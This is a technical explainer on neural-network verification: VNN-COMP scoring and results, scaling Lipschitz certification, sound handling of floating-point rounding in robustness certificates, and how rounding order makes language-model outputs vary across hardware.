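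The result depends on the norm. In the Euclidean norm (straight-line distance), each weight layer has a constant of √2, so the product is 2. The check then certifies every input less than 0.5 away, and the margin reaches zero at (1, 0), which is exactly 0.5 away. The product is tight here partly because the first layer's matrix is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, so it scales every length by √2.

### How VNN-COMP compares the tools

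VNN-COMP lets each team choose between cloud machines of equal cost and limits each benchmark to about six hours in total. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. In 2025, the tool CORA solved 11 of the 12 queries in a benchmark of safety certificates for controllers, but got −40 points because it answered the other one wrong.

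Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025 and one withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, each backed by at least half of the participants, and the extended track had nine. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 of 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. It solved 2,575 of 2,699 queries, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs.

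The right answer to a query is usually unknown, so a claimed proof stands unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample. On a 2025 benchmark with 200 CIFAR-100 queries, the tool NNV claimed 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so they must have contradicted each other on at least 19 queries. Yet both received full points, and NNV won the benchmark. In a second scoring, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the property to within 10^-6 and penalised 19 of NNV's claims. This cut NNV's score on the benchmark to zero and gave α,β-CROWN the full 1,600 points overall.

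SoundnessBench, a benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team, shows the same weakness more clearly because each of its 50 queries in 2025 had a deliberately hidden counterexample. NeuralSAT reported 12 of these false properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. With zero tolerance, both tools earned points for these results, while the second scoring gave them −1,500 and −2,700 points. The tolerance in the 2026 rules still allows contradictory answers to score. A high score is therefore good evidence of speed and reach but weaker evidence that every reported proof is correct.

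The organisers presented the 2026 results on 24 July. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 queries. α,β-CROWN came first again, and vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that only searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, came ninth, ahead of four more elaborate tools.

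### What network sizes mean

The following results for α,β-CROWN are from 2025.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| cGAN, generated road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
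| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu networks show how much verification tools have improved. When researchers first verified these networks, some queries took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and refuting 47.

The number of parameters alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The cGAN networks generate a camera image from five numbers, one of which is a distance, and then use the image to estimate that distance. They can have millions of weights, but a verifier only has to cover a five-dimensional box, which it can split into pieces. VGG-16 takes full-size photographs, and its 18 queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes in every input value.

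Some large regions are also less demanding than they sound. The MetaRoom benchmark covers camera movements of only around 10 micrometres or rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. For a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, the property requires only that at least one bounding box still identifies the object.

The percentages of solved queries are also easy to misread, because the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet teams removed images that a basic linear bound could already certify, which left queries that are harder than average. Verified robust accuracy over a whole test set is easier to interpret. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the 2026 organisers, measured it for six image classifiers with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. The results for four of them are below.

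| Dataset and ε (maximum norm) | Network | Accuracy | Verified robust accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

These networks come from certified training, which computes bounds such as intervals around each training image and adjusts the weights until the bound on the margin is positive. This makes later proofs much easier but lowers accuracy, especially at larger distances. Ordinary training reaches well over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

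Because of the timeouts, these results don't show which of the first two networks is more robust. CNN-7's true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wider network's is between 60.3% and 74.6%.

### Transformers and language models

Attention layers are harder to bound than ReLU layers. Their scores are products of two quantities that both depend on the input, so errors in the two compound. If each factor lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the product can range from 0.81 to 1.21. Softmax then exponentiates the scores, so if a score can move by 1 in either direction, its exponential can vary by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

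The ViT benchmark tests verification tools on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them with attention. To make proofs feasible, the α,β-CROWN team built networks with only two or three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters, and replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear function once training ends. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. In 2025, α,β-CROWN certified 125 of 200 selected images against changes of one grey level per colour value, within 100 seconds each, while PyRAT certified 83.

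The competition's safeNLP benchmark comes closest to language models. It uses sentences addressed to chatbots, including questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and requests for medical advice. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the vector. Variants of each sentence, including typing errors and paraphrases, are also turned into vectors, and the smallest 30-dimensional box around them defines the region to check. The tool must prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same class.

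α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 queries in 2025, proving 433 and finding counterexamples for 647. A proof covers every variant used to draw the box, provided that Sentence-BERT produces the same vectors again. It doesn't cover a new paraphrase whose vector falls outside the box, and it establishes nothing about Sentence-BERT. A counterexample, in turn, may be a vector that no sentence has.

A language model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, has about 90,000 times as many parameters as the larger network in the ViT benchmark. Most of the language model's tasks also lack a specification.

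### Two billion parameters with a Lipschitz bound

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) certify image classifiers with up to two billion parameters, about 14 times as many as VGG-16. They use the Lipschitz check, so certifying an image requires little more than evaluating the network once. The check can succeed only because they designed the whole network to have a small Lipschitz constant.

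Every layer in LipNeXt has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the Euclidean norm, so the product of these constants is also 1 at any depth. The weight matrices are orthogonal. The network replaces ReLU with an activation that takes the absolute value of some components and leaves the others unchanged.

LipNeXt combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of the components by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution that treats each channel separately and wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign. They leave out attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. An attention score multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, so it behaves like x², whose slope grows without limit.

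Training has to keep the matrices orthogonal, which an ordinary weight update would not do. Each LipNeXt update multiplies the matrix by another that is very nearly orthogonal, and a correction after each pass through the training data removes the accumulated error. This procedure let the researchers scale up, but it also means the method can't certify a network already trained in the usual way.

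They tested the two-billion-parameter version on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained a separate model for each distance.

| Euclidean distance | LipNeXt accuracy | LipNeXt verified robust accuracy | Best earlier verified robust accuracy in their comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% (86 million parameters, extra training images) |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 14.2% (51 million parameters) |

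Hu and colleagues report improvements of 3 and 8 percentage points. The 8-point figure matches the table, although the earlier model was about forty times smaller. At 36/255, LipNeXt leads the best earlier result by only half a point. That earlier model, BRONet, was trained on additional computer-generated images, unlike LipNeXt. Ordinary accuracy rose more at this distance, from 52.3% to 57.0%, but conventional ImageNet classifiers exceed 80%.

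More parameters didn't always help on smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered verified robust accuracy at a distance of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated training images, a model with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% accuracy and 55.8% verified robust accuracy.

The certified distances are also small for photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean distance of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 grey levels. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a VGG-16 input image, each value can change by less than a tenth of a grey level. Changing every value by a full grey level moves the image by √150,528/255, or about 1.5, which is outside even the larger of the two regions.

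Randomized smoothing requires less of the network. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the class that the network predicts most often. The guarantee applies to this averaged classifier rather than the original network, and it is probabilistic because the program can only sample the noise. NNV also has a probabilistic mode for networks and input regions that are too large for its exact methods.

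## Rounding error in certificates

The Lipschitz check certifies an input if its margin is larger than L·ε. The proof behind the check assumes that the network uses real arithmetic, but the network and usually the certifier run on rounded numbers. Rounding can change the network's predicted class somewhere in the certified region. It can also make the certifier overestimate the margin or underestimate L, and so accept an input that should fail.

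The two-input network illustrates the first problem. At (1, −2^-20), it predicts class B with a margin over A of 2^-19, or 32u, where u = 2^-24 is the unit roundoff of float32. The point (1, −2^-25) is 15.5u away. The margin's Lipschitz constant is 2 in the Euclidean norm, so the margin can fall by at most 31u over that distance. This is less than 32u, so the check certifies the region.

In real arithmetic this is correct, and B's logit still exceeds A's by u at the second point. But in float32, both logits there round to 1. If argmax takes the first class in a tie, the program returns A. The certificate is then false for the deployed network, even though the certifier made no rounding error.

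### Early counterexamples

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for false certificates from MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns each query into a mixed-integer program. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. Then they took the image from the certified region whose margin was almost the smallest there and tried tiny random changes to it.

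They repeated this for 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, each with five implementations of convolution from the PyTorch library, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, the running program gave a different class to an image in a region that MIPVerify had certified. Of these 82 cases, 66 involved CIFAR-10, and 32 involved Winograd convolution, a fast method that was the least accurate of the five implementations.

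A complete verifier is especially vulnerable to this problem because it certifies regions that reach almost to the decision boundary. Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN, which uses linear bounds without splitting, on the MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 originals but none of the darkened versions, so its looser bounds happened to prevent false certificates on the darkened images.

Rounding in the certifier's own computation is the subject of Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*. Their simplest case is a linear classifier, which returns the sign of w·x + b. Its exact certified radius is the distance to the decision boundary,

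R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. If the certifier rounds R up, a point that lies just beyond the boundary may still count as inside the radius. With enough inputs, they found such points for about half of their randomly generated classifiers.

That figure depends on how Jin and colleagues measured distance. Computing the distance between two points also involves rounding, which can make the result slightly too small. When they used a guaranteed upper bound on the distance instead, the share fell to about 5%. For linear classifiers trained on pairs of MNIST digits, the highest success rates were 23.24% with the ordinary distance and 0.16% with the upper bound. Many of the apparent counterexamples may therefore have been just outside the radius.

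They also found counterexamples for 1,531 (15.8%) of the 9,671 images that a mixed-integer verifier had certified or refuted on an ordinary MNIST network. They used only the ordinary distance in this test, so the figure doesn't separate errors in the verifier from errors in the network or the distance.

Nobody knows in advance how much to subtract from a proven radius to allow for rounding error, so claiming 0.09999 after a proof for 0.1 may not be enough. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with inputs in the billions for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000.

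Rounded interval arithmetic solves this part of the problem. The certifier computes an interval that must contain the exact radius and returns the lower endpoint. After Jin and colleagues made this change for the random linear classifiers, their search found no more counterexamples. The verifier PyRAT also uses rounded intervals. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own computations. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, also describe a significant gap between verifiers' theoretical soundness and their implementations.

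### Whether a loose bound absorbs the rounding

Lipschitz-based certifiers usually overestimate L, so they leave a gap between the certified region and the decision boundary. Murray tested whether this gap is large enough to cover rounding error in the network. He used an existing, formally verified certifier that computes in exact rational arithmetic, so any false certificate would have to come from the network's execution.

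The first search allowed any float32 input. It started from a test image, crossed the decision boundary and repeatedly halved the segment between points on the two sides until it had a certified point and a nearby point with a different class. It found such pairs for naturally trained MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and Murray stopped after 30 for each. The certified distances depended strongly on the number format.

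| Format of the network's execution | Certified distances at which counterexamples appeared |
|---|---|
| float16 | about 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 |
| float32 | about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 |
| float64 | about 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 |

The float32 distances are far too small to matter in photo classification. For comparison, the standard distance for the MNIST network is 0.3. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this allows one pixel to change by 76 grey levels, or all 784 pixels by about 2.7 levels each.

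A second search used only ordinary images, with 8-bit pixel values, at the standard distances of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. For every certified test image, it looked for another image within that distance that the float32 program classified differently, and it found none for any of the three naturally trained networks. The search used projected gradient descent, which can miss counterexamples, so the result is good evidence, but not proof, that no such images exist.

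The result makes sense because a false certificate requires the rounding errors at the two images to use up all the spare margin, including the margin added by overestimating L. In these networks, the errors are tiny and most test images have margin to spare. However, deliberately altering the weights to enlarge rounding errors led to false certificates for ordinary test images at the standard distances. The real-arithmetic check can't distinguish the altered networks from ordinary ones because it doesn't measure rounding errors.

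### Why a larger Lipschitz constant doesn't help

Using a Lipschitz constant for the float32 program instead of the real-arithmetic network is not enough, because rounding makes the program's output change in steps. Two inputs on either side of a step can be extremely close, but their outputs still differ by the full height of the step.

In the two-input network, the float32 margin of A over B is 0 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 2^-25. If x2 increases to the next float32 value, 2^-25 + 2^-48, then 1 − x2 rounds to 1 − 2^-24 instead of 1, and the margin jumps to 2^-24. The margin changes by about 17 million times as much as the input, although its Lipschitz constant in real arithmetic is 2. A constant large enough to cover such jumps would reduce the certified radii to almost zero.

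Murray therefore keeps the real-arithmetic constant and adds a separate bound on the distance between the float32 outputs and the exact ones. This bound has to hold for every input within ε of x, because the certificate covers all of them.

### The deviation from layer to layer

The bound uses two numbers for each layer. The radius r_ℓ is an upper limit on the length of the exact activation vector z_ℓ. The deviation bound D_ℓ is an upper limit on the distance between z_ℓ and the vector that the program computes. Both depend on the spectral norm ‖W‖, which is the largest factor by which a matrix W can stretch a vector.

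For ReLU layers, the radii are

r_0 = ‖x‖ + ε,  r_ℓ = ‖W_ℓ‖·r_(ℓ−1) + ‖b_ℓ‖.

The deviation starts at D_0 = 0 because the program receives its float32 input exactly. From there,

D_ℓ = α_ℓ·D_(ℓ−1) + β_ℓ,

α_ℓ = ‖W_ℓ‖ + γ·‖|W_ℓ|‖,

β_ℓ = γ·‖|W_ℓ|‖·r_(ℓ−1) + u·‖b_ℓ‖ + a tiny term for results near zero.

As before, |W_ℓ| holds the absolute values of the weights. For a layer with n inputs, γ stands for γ_(n+1), the usual bound for a dot product with the index raised by one to account for adding the bias.

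The factor α_ℓ bounds how much layer ℓ can amplify errors from earlier layers. The exact weights amplify them by at most ‖W_ℓ‖, and rounding adds a little more. The term β_ℓ bounds the new errors in this layer. Computing a rounded product is equivalent to changing each weight by a relative amount of at most γ and then computing exactly. The signs of these changes are unknown, so the bound uses |W_ℓ|, in which positive and negative weights can't cancel. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so it needs no extra term.

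Floating-point filters for a single input multiply the incoming error bounds by |W|, the matrix of absolute weights, which enlarges them by a factor of about 13 per layer in the ten-layer network with random weights. A bound on the length of the whole error vector gives less detail but grows much more slowly with depth, because each layer multiplies it by the spectral norm of W, which is only about 2.8 for one of those matrices.

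### Overflow

The error model holds only if every result fits in the number format, so the certifier also has to rule out overflow for every input in the region. It does this one layer at a time. The computed input to layer ℓ has length at most r_(ℓ−1) + D_(ℓ−1). Multiplying this bound by the length of the longest row of W_ℓ gives an upper bound S on the sum of the absolute values of the products in any dot product. Multiplying it instead by the largest absolute weight gives an upper bound M on the absolute value of any single product.

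If F_max is the largest finite number in the format, the certifier checks that

M < F_max and S·(1 + γ_n) + max|b_ℓ| < F_max,

again with a tiny extra term on the left of the second inequality. When both conditions hold, the layer can't overflow, and the certifier can safely compute D_ℓ and move on to the next layer. The order matters because D_ℓ is valid only after this check, while the check for layer ℓ needs D_(ℓ−1).

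Float32 numbers go up to about 3.4 × 10^38, and all of Murray's models passed easily in that format.

### The final test

At the last layer, the certifier needs the error in the difference between two logits. Let w_A and w_B be the rows of weights for classes A and B, and let D and r be the deviation bound and radius for the layer before. Apart from the bias and near-zero terms, the error is at most

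E = (‖w_A − w_B‖ + γ·‖|w_A| + |w_B|‖)·D + γ·‖|w_A| + |w_B|‖·r.

The terms with γ use the sum of the two absolute rows because the program rounds the two logits separately, so their errors may have opposite signs.

The certifier calculates E twice. E_centre covers the input x itself, with ε set to zero in the radii, and E_ball covers every input within ε. If m̂ is the margin that the float32 program computes, the certificate requires

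m̂(x) − L·ε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0

for every competing class.

To see why both errors are necessary, take any input x′ in the region and write m for the exact margin. Then

m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball,

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L·ε,

m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − E_centre.

The first inequality relates the float32 program's margin at x′ to that of the real-arithmetic network. The second uses the Lipschitz constant, which is valid only in real arithmetic, to relate the network's margins at x′ and x. The third returns to the float32 program at x, where the certifier can compute the margin. Together, they imply that m̂(x′) is at least the left side of the test, so if the test succeeds, the program predicts the same class at x′ as at x.

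The method correctly rejects the false certificate from the two-input network. To apply it, treat h1 and h2 as a hidden layer that a final layer copies to the logits. The first weight matrix has ‖W‖ = √2 and ‖|W|‖ = 2, and γ is about 3u. The input has length almost exactly 1, so

D_1 ≈ 3u × 2 × 1 = 6u,

E ≈ √2 × 6u + 3u × √2 × √2 ≈ 14.5u.

E_centre and E_ball are nearly equal because the region is so small. The test gives 32u − 31u − 29u = −28u, so the certifier issues no certificate. At this input, it would accept only distances below about 1.5u.

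At (1, 0.5), where the margin is 1, the same correction hardly matters. The largest certified distance falls from 0.5 by roughly one millionth.

### Using a float64 run

The bounds above are pessimistic because they assume that every layer stretches its input as much as its weights allow, which rarely happens with real inputs. Murray tightens them by also running the network in float64, which represents every float32 weight exactly and has rounding errors about 500 million times smaller than float32's.

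At the centre x, the certifier can simply measure how far the two runs differ. If D_64 is the worst-case deviation of the float64 run, then the float32 activations before the last layer differ from the exact ones by at most

‖ẑ_32 − ẑ_64‖ + D_64.

This replaces the worst-case D in E_centre.

A measurement at x can supply smaller radii for the recurrence, although it can't directly show the deviation at other inputs. The radius at layer ℓ is the length of the float64 activation vector at x, plus ε times the product of the spectral norms up to that layer, plus D_64 for that layer. This sum is at least the length of the exact activation vector at any input in the region. The smaller radii reduce the new rounding error β_ℓ at each layer and therefore E_ball.

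The result is still a proof because the certifier adds a rigorous bound to each value it measures. The method requires an extra float64 run, so it is best suited to evaluating a network before deployment.

### Safe bounds on spectral norms

All of these formulas need upper bounds on spectral norms. A common method, power iteration, approaches the norm from below, so stopping early makes L too small and can produce a false certificate.

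An easy upper bound is the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. On Murray's models, this and another simple bound were 4 to 16 times too large for each hidden layer. Multiplied over all the layers, the overestimate reached a factor of 10^4 to 10^10.

Gram iteration improves the Frobenius bound. It starts with A_0 = W and computes

A_k = (A_(k−1))ᵀ·A_(k−1),

where ᵀ exchanges rows and columns. Each step squares the spectral norm, so the spectral norm of W is the 2^k-th root of the spectral norm of A_k. Replacing the latter by the Frobenius norm gives

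‖W‖ ≤ (‖A_k‖_F)^(1/2^k).

The root shrinks the overestimate at every step. For the first layer of the two-input network, the true norm is √2, or about 1.4142. The bound starts at 2, falls to 1.68 after one step and 1.54 after two, and reaches 1.4143 after twelve.

The earlier verified certifier did these calculations in exact rational arithmetic, which took tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network's first layer. Murray instead computes the large matrix products in float64 and adds a proven bound on their rounding error. The program scales the matrices at each step to prevent overflow and rounds the final square roots upwards. It tracks the errors in rational arithmetic, which takes much less computation than the products. For the whole CIFAR-10 network this took 19.5 seconds, and the bounds agreed with the exact-arithmetic ones to within a relative difference of 3.5 × 10^-11 per layer.

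### How many certificates remain

Murray tested the method on six float32 networks. Of the three additional networks, two classify handwritten characters from EMNIST, into 62 and 47 classes, and one classifies particle-physics data from HIGGS. The table lists the share of all test inputs, including misclassified ones, that received a certificate.

| Dataset | Euclidean distance | Real arithmetic | Float32, worst-case bounds | Float32, with float64 measurements |
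|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The certifier rejected every false certificate that the counterexample searches had found. Accounting for rounding lowered the result by a quarter of a percentage point on MNIST and by 27 points on CIFAR-10, where the float64 measurements recovered about half of the loss.

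The CIFAR-10 result is mainly due to the length of the input vectors relative to the certified distance ε. CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as long as ε, compared with 35 times for 62-class EMNIST. Longer inputs produce larger rounding errors, while a smaller ε makes L·ε smaller. The average rounding allowance was slightly larger than the average L·ε for CIFAR-10, but only 8% as large for EMNIST. Network size doesn't explain the result, because the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and lost only 1.16 points.

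Most of the lost CIFAR-10 certificates may well have been true. The search at the standard distance found no counterexample to any of them, and Murray's bounds are for the worst case. The task was already difficult without rounding, since attacks found a different class within the permitted distance for 33.4% of the test images. Another 20.5% had neither a real-arithmetic certificate nor a counterexample.

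The penalty also grows with network width. On a sample of 10,000 HIGGS inputs, it rose from 0.42 percentage points with 128 neurons per hidden layer to 5.93 points with 1,024. Using the measurements reduced it to at most 1.4 points.

The method certified exactly the same inputs in float64 as in real arithmetic. It certified none in float16, because it rejects the CIFAR-10 network in that format and the error allowance exceeded every margin for the other networks. A user who needs these guarantees and can tolerate slower inference could therefore deploy in float64 and lose almost no certified inputs.

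### How DeepPoly accounts for rounding

A few general verifiers also account for rounding in the network. The best known is DeepPoly, which is part of the ERAN toolkit and uses linear bound propagation. Its GPU version, GPUPoly, computes the backward substitutions as large matrix products in interval arithmetic.

Murray explains that GPUPoly handles its own rounding and the network's separately. It rounds interval endpoints outwards in its own calculations. To cover the network's rounding, it also widens every product in these calculations by one unit in its last place in each direction. It adds nothing for the network's additions because its own sums use the same number format and already round outwards, which keeps the network's rounded sums between the analysis's lower and upper sums.

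With this design, the analysis must use the same precision as the network it certifies, so a float32 network needs a float32 analysis. But in float32, GPUPoly's own outward rounding accumulates through all the substitutions, and the final intervals are often too wide to certify anything.

To compare the two methods more generously, Murray modified GPUPoly to widen products by the rounding error of float32 while keeping its float64 analysis. The table gives verified robust accuracy, which counts only verified inputs that the network also classified correctly. The Lipschitz results include the float64 measurements.

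| Dataset | Lipschitz, real arithmetic | Lipschitz, float32 | DeepPoly, real arithmetic | DeepPoly, modified for float32 | DeepPoly, original float32 analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
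| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

In real arithmetic, DeepPoly certifies more CIFAR-10 images than the Lipschitz method, but it loses more than nine tenths of them once the analysis includes float32 rounding. DeepPoly adds rounding error at every product, and the widened intervals then pass through all the remaining substitutions. The Lipschitz method adds a single allowance for rounding to the final margin.

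The comparison makes ERAN's task easier in two ways. First, ERAN works with the maximum norm, so Murray gave it a box that fits inside his Euclidean ball and therefore contains a smaller set of inputs. For MNIST, he divided the ball's radius of 0.3 by √784 to get a box half-width of about 0.0107. Second, the modified version of ERAN underestimates the error in float32 additions and ignores the rounding of inputs, so it isn't a sound float32 verifier.

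However, the choice of networks favours the Lipschitz method. All of them were trained to have a small global Lipschitz bound, which isn't what DeepPoly needs, so these results don't show how the tools would compare on networks trained for DeepPoly. For the networks tested, the drop in score between real arithmetic and float32 is more informative than the absolute scores.

The Lipschitz certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor. The modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on an NVIDIA A10 GPU. The Lipschitz certifier's times exclude the initial computation of spectral norms, which took 5 to 91 seconds for each image network.

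### Rounding in a mixed-integer program

Complete verifiers can also include rounding in the query they give to a solver. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) take this approach with FMIPVerify in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*. Murray describes FMIPVerify as mixed-integer programming over a real-interval abstraction, meaning that the solver works with real intervals that enclose the possible floating-point results.

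The two-input network shows the idea. Suppose x1 = 1 and x2 lies between 0 and 1, so both sums are positive. Instead of requiring h1 = 1 + x2 and h2 = 1 − x2 exactly, an encoding of this kind would allow

(1 − u)(1 + x2) ≤ h1 ≤ (1 + u)(1 + x2),

(1 − u)(1 − x2) ≤ h2 ≤ (1 + u)(1 − x2).

The smallest possible margin h1 − h2 is then 2·x2 − 2u. The solver can prove that A scores strictly higher than B whenever x2 is larger than u = 2^-24. It correctly fails to prove the claim at x2 = 2^-25, where the float32 program returns a tie. Between these two values, the program chooses A, but the solver can't prove it because the encoding allows combinations of rounding errors that can't occur together.

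Yang and colleagues report that FMIPVerify verifies robustness for floating-point ReLU networks significantly better than established complete tools such as MIPVerify. According to Murray, they used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, and their models were about a tenth of the size of his, the smallest of which has 216,000 parameters.

Jia and Rinard point out that mixed-integer solvers normally compute in floating point, so the solver's own rounding can lead to a wrong answer even when the encoding is correct. Exact solvers exist, but they are slower, and the verifier would also have to calculate every number in the query exactly. Alternatively, the verifier could use a solver that rounds its bounds outwards.

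### Limits of the float32 guarantee

Murray's program handles dense networks, in which every neuron in a layer receives every output of the previous layer. The hidden layers must use ReLU, and the last layer must have no activation function. The mathematics also covers other activations that introduce no rounding, such as the absolute value, and probably convolutions with zero padding. It would need additional error terms for tanh, sigmoid, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), and batch normalisation that runs as a separate step.

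The proof also assumes standard rounding to nearest and accurate handling of numbers close to zero. Some software replaces these numbers with zero to save time. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in float32 and float64, so he ran the experiments with a different program. He also derived a version of the bound for such software, which raises the absolute error allowance for each operation in float32 from 2^-150 to 2^-126. This is still negligible beside ordinary margins. He has checked the main theory in a proof assistant, but not yet this derivation.

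The guarantee does not cover fused operations or accelerators that sum float16 products in float32. Modelling the arithmetic of these accelerators could make float16 networks certifiable.

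## Order of operations and hardware differences

The engineer who deploys a network rarely chooses the order in which it adds numbers. That order depends on the software library, the processor and even how many other requests a server is handling. The same weights and input can therefore give different outputs on different machines, or on one machine at different times. Murray's certifier covers every order of addition within a dot product, but a verifier that calculates its bounds in one particular order may not cover the others.

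### Where the differences come from

Between 2^24 and 2^25, float32 numbers are 2 apart, so a program can't store the exact sum of 2^24, 1, 1 and 1. The number it returns depends on how it groups the additions.

| Grouping | Result in float32 |
|---|---|
| ((2^24 + 1) + 1) + 1 | 2^24 |
| (2^24 + 1) + (1 + 1) | 2^24 + 2 |
| 2^24 + ((1 + 1) + 1) | 2^24 + 4 |

GPUs produce different groupings because they split long sums among many threads. A kernel is the program a GPU runs for one operation, such as a matrix product. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a kernel adds in three stages. Each thread adds the numbers it holds, then groups of threads (32 on NVIDIA hardware) combine their partial sums, and finally the groups combine theirs. Changing the number of threads changes the expression tree. In the example, one thread working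 from left to right would return 2^24, while two threads with two terms each would return 2^24 + 2.

Engineers choose these settings for speed, and the fastest choice depends on the size of the matrices. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library picks a kernel based on the matrix dimensions, using rules that NVIDIA doesn't publish. A driver update can also change the result, because the driver sometimes does the final translation into machine code.

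A fused multiply-add can also change the result, because it computes a·b + c with one rounding instead of two. If a = b = 1 + 2^-12 and c = −(1 + 2^-11), the exact product a·b is 1 + 2^-11 + 2^-24. Separate operations return 0 because float32 rounds the product to 1 + 2^-11 before adding c. The fused operation keeps the last term and returns 2^-24.

All these effects grow as precision falls. Language models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the range of float32 but only eight binary digits in the significand. In bfloat16, adding 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 from left to right gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1.

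### How much language models' answers vary

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. With greedy decoding, the program picks the token with the largest logit, so in exact arithmetic the same prompt would always produce the same text. But a rounding difference between two runs can change which of two nearly tied tokens is picked, and the runs then continue from different texts.

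Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* with four models of seven or eight billion parameters. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of prompts processed together). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy on the mathematics competition AIME 2024 across the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

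| Model | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer, so they have more chances to diverge. The test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the largest figure corresponds to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in bfloat16 was 1.04 points.

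The texts varied much more than the scores. In bfloat16, the length of that model's answer to an AIME problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. In one pair of runs, the two leading candidates for the next word were "know" and "have". One configuration gave them probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91%, while the other gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, enough to reverse the choice.

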